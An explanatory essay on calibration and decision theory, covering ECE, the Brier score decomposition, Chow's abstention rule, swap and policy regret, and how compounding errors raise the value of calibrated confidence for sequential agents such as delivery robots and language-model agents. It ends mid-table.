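# Does calibrated confidence help agents that make sequences of decisions?

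## Confidence, calibration and sequences of decisions

In forecasting and machine learning, confidence is the probability a system reports that its own output is right. The output may be a single prediction, one step of a task or the whole task. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is a familiar example. An image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) produces a confidence with every label, and a language model will give one when asked. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence should be right.

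Researchers mostly justify work on calibration by pointing to decisions that depend on confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a self-driving car. If the car's detection network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake.

A delivery robot has to decide over and over whether to drive on. Suppose its classifier checks the path ahead every second, and the robot drives on after each of 300 "clear road" reports, whose confidence averages 97%. If that confidence is calibrated, about nine of the reports were wrong. The average doesn't show how much harm those errors did, which depends partly on whether confidence was lower on them and whether any of them left the robot stuck. Does calibrated confidence help an agent whose later steps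 depend on its earlier ones, and does it help in the same way as it helps an agent that decides once?

### What calibration measures

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

Pr(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If confidence is calibrated, we expect 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 to be correct. Calibration compares each confidence value with the success rate of all the predictions that received it, so a group at 0.8 may well consist of 80 easy cases and 20 hopeless ones.

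Nobody can check the condition at every value of p with a finite amount of data, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare bin by bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |fₖ − cₖ|

Here bin k holds nₖ of the N predictions, fₖ is the fraction of them that were right, and cₖ is their average confidence. Zero is the best score. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates the ECE for nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads, using five bins. The top bin holds three predictions with an average confidence of 0.87, and two of the three are right, so the gap is 0.20 and its weight is one third. The other two occupied bins have gaps of 0.045 and 0.0625, and the ECE is 0.104. This result depends heavily on the choice of bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give an ECE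 of about 0.18, or 0.24 if the one prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above instead of the bin below.

ECE also ignores the probabilities of all labels except the one the classifier picked. Pavlovic gives the example of two models that both report "no creature" with the same confidence but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". They get the same score, although there may be good reason for a car to respond differently to the two reports.

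Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer image network reported confidence well above its accuracy, while the confidence of a small network of an older design roughly matched its accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image networks are instead underconfident on pictures like those they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but reported lower confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out data, cut the ECE to 0.016. This rescaling adds nothing to what the network can detect in a picture, which is a first hint that calibration and usefulness are different things.

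### The constant forecaster

Suppose that 97% of all stretches of path are clear, and that the robot's classifier always reports a 97% chance that the path is clear, whatever the camera shows. The classifier is perfectly calibrated but no use to the robot, because its reports don't help distinguish clear stretches from blocked ones. According to ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an explanatory article from a machine-learning conference, papers from around the 1980s already used this example to show that good calibration is not enough.

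A measure that exposes the constant forecaster is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the reported probability pₜ and the outcome yₜ, where yₜ is 1 if the report was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)²

Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts. Group the cases by the value reported, so that in group k the forecaster reported pₖ and a fraction fₖ came out right. The mean squared error within the group is (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging fₖ(1 − fₖ) over the groups gives r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate of right cases, minus the spread of the fₖ around r. Hence

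Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − r)² + r(1 − r)

Murphy calls the three terms, from left to right, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between reports, and it is subtracted because more resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, interprets reliability as the improvement a forecaster would gain by replacing each report with the success rate observed for that report. Resolution is then the margin by which this corrected forecaster beats someone who always states r.

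The constant forecaster has only one group, in which p = f = r. Reliability and resolution are both zero, and the score is r(1 − r). For the robot, this is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291.

The robot's confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right cases above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn right case has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An invented example shows how much discrimination and calibration can differ. Three classifiers label the same 1,000 stretches of path, of which 970 are clear and 30 are blocked. All three label every stretch "clear", so each is right 97% of the time.

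| Classifier | Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 97% on all 1,000 stretches | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.50 |
| Discriminating | 99% on 900 stretches, 79% on 100 | 0 | 0.0255 | 0.81 |
| Inflated | 99.9% on the same 900, 95% on the same 100 | 0.024 | 0.0281 | 0.81 |

The discriminating classifier gives 79% confidence to 100 stretches, which contain 21 of the 30 obstructions. A robot that slows down whenever confidence is below 90% therefore meets nine obstructions at full speed, compared with all thirty if it used the constant classifier. The inflated classifier sorts the stretches in the same way as the discriminating one but reports higher confidence, so the robot never slows down under the 90% rule. If the threshold is raised to 97%, the robot behaves exactly as it did before the inflation.

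Any strictly increasing rescaling changes the reported numbers, and with them the calibration, but it keeps the cases in the same order, and discrimination depends only on that order. The ICLR Blogposts article notes that every decision threshold on the old scale therefore has an exact counterpart on the new one, which anyone with a record of past outcomes can find. Without such a record, the threshold has to come from the reported numbers themselves, and calibration is then useful. Zhu and Ebert, two forecast-verification specialists, note that statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability (calibration) but cannot improve resolution, the ability to separate cases with different outcomes.

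The same article criticizes the self-driving car example in Guo and colleagues' introduction. A car that turns to its other sensors when its detector reports low confidence needs that confidence to be lower where the detector is more likely to be wrong, and calibration does not ensure this. The objection seems correct, and it applies to much of the later literature, which often repeats the motivation along with the metric.

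Sharpness is how far the reported probabilities move away from the average rate towards 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat it as a property of the forecasts alone and advise forecasters to maximize it subject to calibration. The calibration condition is necessary because a forecaster who answers 0% or 100% by coin toss is as sharp as anyone can be. For calibrated forecasters, the advice follows from Murphy's formula. If pₖ equals fₖ in every group, the resolution term is the variance of the reports, so a calibrated forecaster whose reports spread more widely has a better Brier score.

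Language-model agents (language models that work through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code) show the same split in practice. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for verbal confidence, meaning a probability the model states in words or figures. Stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate under all three, but it still helped to rank likelier successes above likelier failures. The figures need recalibrating before they can be read as probabilities.

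Roboticists call a classifier introspective if it lowers its confidence when its training has left it less prepared to classify a case. This usage goes back to *Knowing When We Don't Know*, a 2013 paper by Grimmett, Paul and colleagues at Oxford. Introspective estimation, in this sense, means estimating a system's reliability on a given case using the system itself.

### One decision, many decisions, and sequences

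The value of calibrated confidence depends on how an agent's decisions affect one another. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* describes the simplest case. An agent receives an observation that carries some information about a hidden state of the world, then acts once, and its payoff depends on the state and the action. The agent cannot alter the process that produces states and observations. This is a one-shot decision, whose outcome does not affect any later decision. A medical program that must either name a diagnosis or pass the scan to a human is close to this case.

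Decisions that don't affect one another can be treated as many separate one-shot decisions. The ICLR Blogposts article gives the example of a bank that grants loans according to each customer's predicted chance of default. One customer's default does not change who applies next, so the bank cares about the average outcome, which is where calibration is strongest. If a calibrated classifier reports 0.6 for half of its cases and 0.4 for the rest, its owner can expect it to be right half of the time before seeing any outcomes. The bank can likewise estimate the profit from any lending threshold in advance. Discrimination, the model's ability to tell defaulters from other customers, still limits that profit. If a calibrated model has no discrimination, the bank can at best correctly predict that it will make no profit.

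In sequential decisions, each choice changes the situations or payoffs that follow. A robot that steers left, for example, gets different camera images than it would have if it had steered right. Evaluating an action therefore means considering where it leads as well as its immediate payoff. Confidence in one step also differs from confidence in the whole task, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that perfect calibration on each step does not guarantee perfect calibration on the whole task.

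A less obvious difference concerns the calibration condition itself. The probability in Pr(right | confidence = p) is an average over some population of cases. The bank's customers arrive largely regardless of its earlier decisions, whereas a robot partly selects its own cases by moving. Suppose engineers calibrated its classifier on pictures taken from the middle of the pavement, and one bad swerve leaves it facing a hedge at an odd angle. If it then reports 97% confidence, the engineers have no record of how often such reports are right in that situation. Grimmett and colleagues made the related point that, in robotics generally, the assumption that training data and working data come from the same source routinely fails.

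Results on image classifiers suggest that the problem is real. Hekler and colleagues recalibrated networks on ordinary images, then tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. For one network, EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE relative to no recalibration, by 0.018 at the second-heaviest level of corruption and 0.034 at the heaviest. The images came from a benchmark and did not result from an agent's actions, so the experiment supports the worry about robots only by analogy.

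### Mistakes that accumulate and mistakes that agents undo

One argument that good confidence estimates matter more in sequences of decisions is that mistakes accumulate. A robot that misjudges its position on a map at the first corner will compare every later picture with the wrong street. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model agents, where an early misjudgment may amplify later errors until the agent gives a wrong answer with high confidence. By this argument, a warning at the first doubtful step is worth far more than preventing a single error, because it also protects every later step.

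In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five language models on long research questions and asked for a confidence figure at every step. The final figure in a trajectory (the whole series of an agent's actions and observations on one task) separated successes from failures well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tried averaged better than 0.60. They attributed this largely to path switching, in which agents dropped one line of search and started another, so low confidence halfway through often referred to an idea the agent was about to abandon. A supervisor who stopped agents for low confidence at that point would have ended some runs that were going to succeed.

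A wrong turn in a web search wastes a few queries, and the delivery robot can back out of a blocked alley. But if the robot falls down a staircase, it cannot get back up. The fall is an unrecoverable error, a mistake after which the task can no longer succeed. When a task contains such errors, the robot's confidence needs to drop before it reaches the top step, and an ECE averaged over 300 stretches of pavement gives very little information about whether it does.

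## What calibrated confidence guarantees for a single decision

Suppose an agent has to label one input, and can either use a classifier's answer or ask an expert. Four in five inputs are easy and the rest are hard. The classifier is right on 99% of the easy inputs and 79% of the hard ones. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expert is always right, but asking reduces the reward by 0.02, to 0.98.

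If the agent can't tell easy inputs from hard ones, it has to treat them all alike. Never asking gives 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95 on average, and always asking gives 0.98. An agent that asks only on hard inputs gets 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.988. Confidence that separates easy inputs from hard ones therefore adds 0.008 to the best result possible without it.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to ask comes from C. K. Chow, who was working on automatic character recognition in the 1950s. Let p be the probability that the classifier is right, L the loss from a wrong answer, and c the cost of abstaining (here, of asking the expert). An agent that uses the classifier's answer loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. An agent that abstains loses c for certain. It should therefore act when

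(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

In the example L is 1 and c is 0.02, so the agent should use the classifier's answer when its confidence is above 98%. If wrong answers are twice as bad, the threshold rises to 99%. The success rate on easy inputs is also 99%, so on those inputs using the answer and abstaining are equally good. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any number of labels and for mistakes that differ in seriousness. The agent calculates the expected loss of each label. It abstains if the smallest expected loss exceeds c, and otherwise gives the label with that loss.

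The gain from confidence reports depends on the expert's price. Below 0.01 the agent should always ask, and above 0.21 it should never ask, so in both cases the reports don't change what it does. The largest gain is 0.032, when the expert costs 0.05. At that price, always asking and never asking both yield 0.95, so an agent without confidence reports has no reason to prefer either.

### Why trusting a calibrated forecast is the best rule

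Chow's rule uses the true probability of being right, but the agent only has the reported one. If the reported probability is calibrated, the agent can safely use it instead. Simeone gives a short proof of this, building on a result from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

Let y be 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let U(a, y) be the payoff from action a. Take all the cases in which the classifier reports confidence p. If the agent takes action a in all of them, its average payoff is

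Pr(y = 1 | p) · U(a, 1) + Pr(y = 0 | p) · U(a, 0).

Calibration means that Pr(y = 1 | p) = p, so this equals

p · U(a, 1) + (1 − p) · U(a, 0).

An agent that trusts the report calculates this second expression for every action and takes the action with the highest value. Any other rule based only on the report also selects an action in these cases, so its average payoff can't be higher. Randomizing doesn't help, because it gives a weighted average of the same values. This holds for every p, so no rule based on the report alone beats trusting it.

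The proof also shows that the agent can calculate its average payoff before it sees any outcomes. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these two guarantees "no regrets" and "no surprises". The table compares what a trusting agent expects with what it gets when the example classifier reports its confidence in five different ways.

| Confidence reported | Calibrated? | What a trusting agent does | Payoff it expects | Payoff it gets |
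|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every input | Yes | Always asks | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 99% on easy inputs, 79% on hard | Yes | Asks on hard inputs | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| 100% when right, 0% when wrong | Yes | Asks only when the classifier is wrong | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 99% on every input | No | Never asks | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| 99.9% on easy inputs, 98.5% on hard | No | Never asks | 0.996 | 0.950 |

If the classifier also reports 99% on hard inputs, an agent that trusts the report gets 0.95, while one that ignores it and always asks gets 0.98. Miscalibrated confidence can therefore be worse than none. The theorem rules this out for calibrated confidence, because it covers every rule based on the report, including ignoring it.

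The forecasters in the first three rows are all calibrated, and the theorem holds for each of them, but their payoffs differ by up to 0.019 because they differ in sharpness. The first row is the constant forecaster again. Trusting it is optimal, but the agent gets only the payoff it could have had anyway.

The theorem also compares trusting the report only with other ways of using the same report. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica Hullman warns that people easily forget this when they describe calibration as enough for good decisions. Doctors, for example, usually have information about a patient that the model lacks. In the worked example, suppose a tenth of the easy inputs have glare, all the errors on easy inputs occur among them, and the agent can see the glare. The classifier is then right on only 90% of the inputs with glare, although its reported 99%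 confidence is still calibrated across all easy inputs. An agent that also asks whenever it sees glare gets 0.9944, compared with 0.988 for one that just trusts the report.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular case. Zhao and colleagues' main example is a hospital that uses a skin-disease classifier. They note that the hospital can rely on the average loss across its patients but can't assure any one patient that their own expected loss is low. Hullman similarly points out that a doctor may have to defend a single decision in court, where a good average is a weak defense.

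### Swap regret over many unconnected decisions

A version of the same guarantee applies to an agent that makes many decisions and later looks back at them. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, describe two ways of measuring how much better the agent could have done. External regret compares the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by taking the same action every time. Swap regret allows changes that depend on which action it took, such as asking every time it used the classifier and using the classifier every time it asked.

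Formally, suppose the agent takes actions a₁, …, a_T and the outcomes are y₁, …, y_T. A swap rule φ replaces each action with another, always in the same way. The agent's swap regret is the largest value, over all swap rules, of

(1/T) Σₜ [U(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − U(aₜ, yₜ)].

An agent that trusts a report of 99% on every input always uses the classifier and gets 0.95 on average. It would have got 0.98 by asking every time instead, so its swap regret is 0.03. An agent that trusts the calibrated reports of 99% and 79% has no swap regret. It uses the classifier when the report is 99% and gets 0.99, which is more than the 0.98 it would have got by asking. When the report is 79%, it asks and gets 0.98, while the classifier would have given it 0.79.

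Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that forecasts are calibrated if and only if every decision maker who trusts them has zero swap regret. One direction follows from the theorem above. If the forecasts are calibrated, the agent's action was best on average for every forecast value, so replacing it can't help.

For the other direction, it is enough to find one decision maker who earns less than she could have whenever calibration fails. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its discussion of testing. She names a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she trusts a forecast of p, her best choice is to name p. If the event happens in a fraction f of the cases where the forecast is p, naming f instead would have raised her average payoff on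 those cases by (p − f)², which is more than zero unless p equals f. Her overall swap regret is the average of (p − f)² over all forecasts, which is the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

The words "every decision maker" matter because miscalibration often does a particular decision maker no harm. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days announced at 40% and on 80% of the days announced at 60%, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change what she does on any day. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the chance is above 70% would leave it at home on the days announced at 60% and get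 wet on most of them.

### What small calibration errors cost

No real classifier is perfectly calibrated, so an agent needs to know how much it loses by trusting one that is slightly off. Hu and Wu measure this by the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if someone corrected the forecasts. They call it calibration decision loss (CDL) and show that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

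The classifier that reports 99% on every input has an ECE of 0.04, so the worst-affected decision maker loses between 0.0016 and 0.08 by trusting it. The agent in the example loses 0.03.

A small error can still flip a choice. Suppose the classifier reports 97.9% on easy inputs instead of 99%. The agent's threshold is 98%, so it now asks the expert about everything and loses all of the 0.008 that confidence had added. In this kind of problem, however, a small error causes only a small loss per decision. If the report q and the true success rate f lie on opposite sides of the threshold t, the wrong choice loses |f − t|, which is never more than the error |f − q|. Here the flip loses 0.01 on each easy input, and the error was 0.011.

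The more serious danger is an error that looks small because of the way it is measured. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who announces a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make this forecaster perfectly calibrated, so measures based on the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster give an error of about 0.0001. But somebody who takes an umbrella whenever the chance exceeds 50% is wrong every day. The exact ECE, which treats the two forecasts separately, is 0.5001. An ECE with one bin from 45% to 55% is zero, because the average forecast in that bin is 50% and it rains on 50% of the days.

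Using narrower bins doesn't fully solve this. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds and never repeat. Each forecast comes with only one outcome, so a swap rule can replace the forecast with that outcome after the fact. The decision maker who names a number therefore has a swap regret of at least 1/9 on the sample, however large the sample is. This means that measuring swap regret on a sample can't test the exact guarantee.

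Bairaktari and colleagues have the agent round each forecast to a coarse grid before acting. Many cases then share the same rounded value, so we can estimate from a sample how often the event happens in each group. The estimation error of a suitably binned ECE falls roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data. They also propose a new measure whose estimation error falls faster, at close to the best possible rate. Gopalan and colleagues instead limit the corrections against which they judge a forecaster. If they allow only corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts, a moderate amount of data is enough, which helps to justify recalibration methods that engineers already use.

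### When ranking is enough

As with the inflated classifier earlier, an agent with a record of past outcomes can make up for miscalibration by moving its threshold. In the last row of the table, any threshold between 98.5% and 99.9% yields 0.988, as much as calibrated confidence does. Franc and colleagues prove that, in general, a score that ranks inputs by their expected loss is as good as the expected loss itself with the right threshold. The same is true if, instead of facing a penalty for abstaining, the agent has to keep its error rate under a fixed limit or answer a fixed share of inputs.

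Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on image classifiers that may abstain. They measured how far each classifier fell short of a perfect ranking, in which it would answer all the inputs it gets right before any it gets wrong. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three networks but left this shortfall largely unchanged. With more than two labels, temperature scaling can reorder some inputs, so small changes are possible. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it changed which inputs got low confidence. For an agent whose threshold is already tuned, working on better ranking is likely to help more than working on recalibration.

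Calibration becomes valuable when the costs change or differ between users. Suppose the expert's price rises from 0.02 to 0.30. An agent with calibrated confidence lowers its threshold to 70% at once, stops asking and gets 0.95. An agent with the old tuned threshold keeps asking on hard inputs and gets 0.932 until someone retunes it. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that sells one classifier to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and costs. The company can't tune a threshold for customers whose costs it doesn't know, but it can supply probabilities that each of them can use.

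A single threshold may also be the wrong fix if the errors in confidence are larger for some labels than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each label.

### Decision calibration

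So far the agent has needed only the probability that the classifier's answer is right, but many decisions require more information. For example, a hospital deciding whether to treat a skin lesion needs the probability of each disease, because leaving a melanoma untreated is much worse than treating a harmless mole. For such decisions, the theorem requires the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated. This means that among all patients who receive the same list, the share with each disease must equal its listed probability. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of diseases, and so does the amount of data needed to check them.

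Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker condition, decision calibration, which depends on the decisions people will actually make. It is defined for a set of loss functions and the decision rules that are best under at least one of them. A forecaster is decision calibrated for the set if, for every pairing of one of these rules with one of these loss functions that has the same actions, the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the actual average loss. This is enough for the "no surprises" guarantee. It also ensures that a decision maker with one of these loss functions can't do better by using the rule that suits another.

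Zhao and colleagues prove that calibrated confidence, in the sense used so far, is exactly decision calibration for the choice between giving a label and abstaining, where all mistakes are equally bad. The ordinary guarantee therefore covers Chow's problem, whatever the penalty for abstaining, but not the hospital's decision about melanoma. When people choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed to check decision calibration grows only polynomially with the number of actions and labels. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that the computation can still be hard, and Zhao and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments.

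One of those experiments used a network that classified pictures of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. When the hospital chose between treating and not treating, its true loss was generally much greater than the loss it had calculated from the network's probabilities. After recalibration, the two nearly matched. In another test, with three possible actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions, recalibration also narrowed this gap, but it improved the hospital's decisions much less, and the true loss fell only slightly.

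An agent that always faces the same decision needs even less from its forecasts. Roth and Shi note that it has no swap regret if the forecasts are right on average within each group of cases where it takes the same action. In the worked example, average confidence only has to equal the success rate among inputs with confidence above 98%, and also among those below 98%. The classifier is then right more than 98% of the time where the agent uses it and less than 98% of the time where the agent asks, so swapping either action for the other would lower the payoff.

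But this guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's. Suppose the classifier reports 99.4% confidence on a fifth of the easy inputs and 98.9% on the rest, while its success rates are 95% and 100%. Average confidence and average success rate are both 99%, so an agent that trusts the reports has no swap regret and still gets 0.988. An agent that knew about the error would also ask when the classifier reports 99.4%, and would get 0.9928. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, emphasize that an agent can have no regret even when a better rule exists.

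They also show why trusting the forecasts is still reasonable for an agent that doesn't know where the errors are. Suppose the agent knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated for its own problem, and it wants the best worst-case result. Trusting the forecasts gives the same average payoff in every situation consistent with that knowledge. In one of these situations every forecast is exactly right, and no rule does better than trusting them. So no other rule can have a higher worst-case payoff. If the forecasts satisfy less than decision calibration, the rule with the best worst-case payoff may not be to trust them. In tests on two datasets, a cautious rule of this kind did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed, and slightly worse when they didn't.

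### When outcomes depend on earlier actions

All of these results compare the agent's actions with other actions it could have taken, while holding the outcomes fixed. In the formula for swap regret, φ replaces aₜ but leaves every yₜ unchanged. This is reasonable for the bank's loans but not for a robot, because the formula leaves out how each action affects what the robot faces next.

Suppose a robot can drive fast or slowly in each round. Driving fast adds 0.1 to the current round's reward, but it shakes the camera, which lowers the reward for both speeds in the next round. After a slow round, the reward is 0.9 for driving slowly and 1.0 for driving fast. After a fast round, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. A robot that always drives fast gets 0.6 per round after the first round. Its swap regret is zero, because driving slowly in any of those rounds would have given it only 0.5. A robot that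 always drives slowly has a higher swap regret, 0.1 per round, even though it gets a higher reward of 0.9 per round.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the agent's payoff with what another course of action would have earned if the environment had responded to it from the start. The fast robot has a policy regret of 0.3. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that, for some payoffs that depend on recent actions, any sequence of actions that does well by one of the two standards does badly by the other. The same distinction appears in current work such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), which studies opponents that adapt to the agent's recent policies.

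Policy regret is also much harder to keep low. The 2012 paper proves that no method can keep it low against every environment that reacts to the agent's actions, although this is possible if the environment responds only to a limited number of recent actions. For example, if the wrong first move ruins everything that follows, and the agent can't know in advance which move is wrong, nothing it learns later will help.

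Calibration guarantees less when forecasts affect what happens. Suppose a traffic service announces a 50% chance of a jam every morning, and just enough drivers stay at home for jams to occur on half of all mornings. The announcement is perfectly calibrated, even if a different one would have prevented most of the jams. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts which influence outcomes in this way can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

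An agent making a sequence of decisions can still use Chow's rule, but the loss L from a wrong answer now includes the mistake's effects on later steps. The 98% threshold is right for an agent that uses the classifier once, but not for one that uses it 20 times in a row and fails if any answer is wrong. To work out L, the agent needs to know the consequences of its actions, so it needs a calibrated model of the world as well as calibrated confidence in each label.

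## How accumulating errors change the value of confidence

Suppose the agent from the worked example now has to label T inputs in a row and gets a payoff of 1 only if every label is right. As before, four inputs in five are easy, the classifier is right on 99% of easy inputs and 79% of hard ones, and each question to the expert reduces the payoff by 0.02. The inputs are independent. The agent finds out about mistakes only at the end, so every error is unrecoverable.

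If the agent never asks, all T labels are right with probability 0.95^T. If it always asks, it is certain to succeed, and its payoff is 1 − 0.02T. An agent without confidence reports could also ask at k of the steps, but it would have to choose them without knowing which labels are more likely to be wrong. Its payoff would be 0.95^(T−k) − 0.02k. This is convex in k, so it is highest at k = 0 or k = T, and asking at only some steps never beats the better of never asking and always asking.

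If confidence separates easy inputs from hard ones, the agent can ask only on the hard ones. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.992, and asking reduces the payoff by an average of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 per step. The payoff over T steps is 0.992^T − 0.004T.

| Steps (T) | Never ask | Always ask | Ask on hard inputs | Gain from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.008 |
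| 5 | 0.774 | 0.900 | 0.941 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.600 | 0.772 | 0.172 |
| 45 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.517 | 0.417 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.469 | 0.392 |
| 100 | 0.006 | −1.000 | 0.048 | 0.042 |

The last column shows the gain from asking only on hard inputs over the better of never asking and always asking. The gain grows at first because the other two policies quickly get worse. Never asking fails too often, and always asking loses too much to questions. The gain peaks at 45 steps. After that, the agent without confidence does best by never asking and earns almost nothing, while the agent with confidence earns less and less. At 100 steps, the agent with confidence still has a 45% chance of getting everything right, but its questions subtract 0.40 from what it earns. From 106 steps on, asking on every hard input is worse than never asking.

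### When to ask at a single step

Let S be the probability that all the other steps succeed, given what the agent plans to do at them. If the agent uses the classifier's answer at this step with confidence p, the whole task succeeds with probability pS. If it asks at a cost of c, the task succeeds with probability S. What it pays at the other steps is the same either way, so it should ask when S − c > pS, or

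(1 − p)S > c.

The agent should ask when the chance of an error at this step, multiplied by the chance S that everything else goes right, exceeds the penalty for asking. This is Chow's rule with S as the loss from a wrong answer. For a single step, S is 1 and the agent should ask if its confidence is below 98%. The threshold falls to 97.7% for 20 steps, where S is 0.992^19 = 0.858, and to 95.6% for 100 steps. The agent should be slightly less careful at each step of a longer task because a mistake only matters if the task would otherwise have succeeded.

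S also includes the steps the agent has already taken. Suppose it reaches the last step and realizes that an answer it used earlier has only a 5% chance of being right. Then S is at most 0.05, and asking about a hard input gains at most 0.21 × 0.05 = 0.0105. That is too little to justify asking for help with a task the agent has probably already failed. So the agent needs to estimate how likely its past steps are to be right, as well as the current one.

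The result is different for 20 unconnected decisions worth 0.05 each, which again put a total of 1 at stake. A wrong answer now loses 0.05, so the threshold for using the classifier falls to 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 60%. The classifier's confidence is above this on both easy inputs (99%) and hard ones (79%). Never asking yields the most, 0.95, compared with 0.912 for asking on hard inputs and 0.60 for always asking. Confidence is therefore worth nothing here, whereas it was worth 0.172 in the 20-step task with the same classifier, expert's price and largest possible payoff.

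Confidence adds more in the connected task because a single mistake there loses about 0.86, compared with 0.05 when the decisions are unconnected. Each of the 20 connected steps puts the whole payoff at risk. If each unconnected decision were worth 1, confidence would add 20 × 0.008 = 0.16, nearly as much as in the connected task, but the agent would then have 20 at stake in total.

In the step rule, S depends on what the agent will do later. If an agent on a 50-step task doesn't plan to ask at any other step, S is 0.95^49 = 0.081, and asking about one hard input gains 0.21 × 0.081 = 0.017. This is less than 0.02, so the agent doesn't ask. By the same reasoning it never asks, and it gets 0.077. If it plans to ask on every hard input, S is 0.675 and asking gains 0.142, so it asks and gets 0.469. Both plans satisfy the rule at every step, so an agent that considers only one step at a time can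 get stuck with the worse one, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

In some systems, help means handing over the rest of the task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior language-model agent that can pass its task to a more capable senior one. Let b be the junior's probability of completing the task correctly, q the senior's reliability, γ the price of handing over, κ the cost of each further step by the junior, and L the loss from a wrong result. Comparing an immediate handover with finishing alone gives the rule to hand over if

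b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

at step t. If the senior is always right and the junior's steps cost nothing, this is Chow's threshold again. With γ = 0.02, L = 1 and κ = 0.0005, the threshold is 99% when 20 steps remain and 98% at the end. It falls because the junior has fewer steps left to pay for. The number the rule needs is task confidence, the probability that the whole task will succeed, and confidence in the current step can't replace it.

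### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the classifier reports 99% on every input, hard or easy. An agent that trusts it never asks, because 0.01 × S is never more than 0.02. The ECE is 0.04 at every task length, but the consequences change a great deal with length.

| Steps (T) | Payoff the overconfident agent expects | Payoff it gets | Payoff with calibrated 99% and 79% | Loss from overconfidence |
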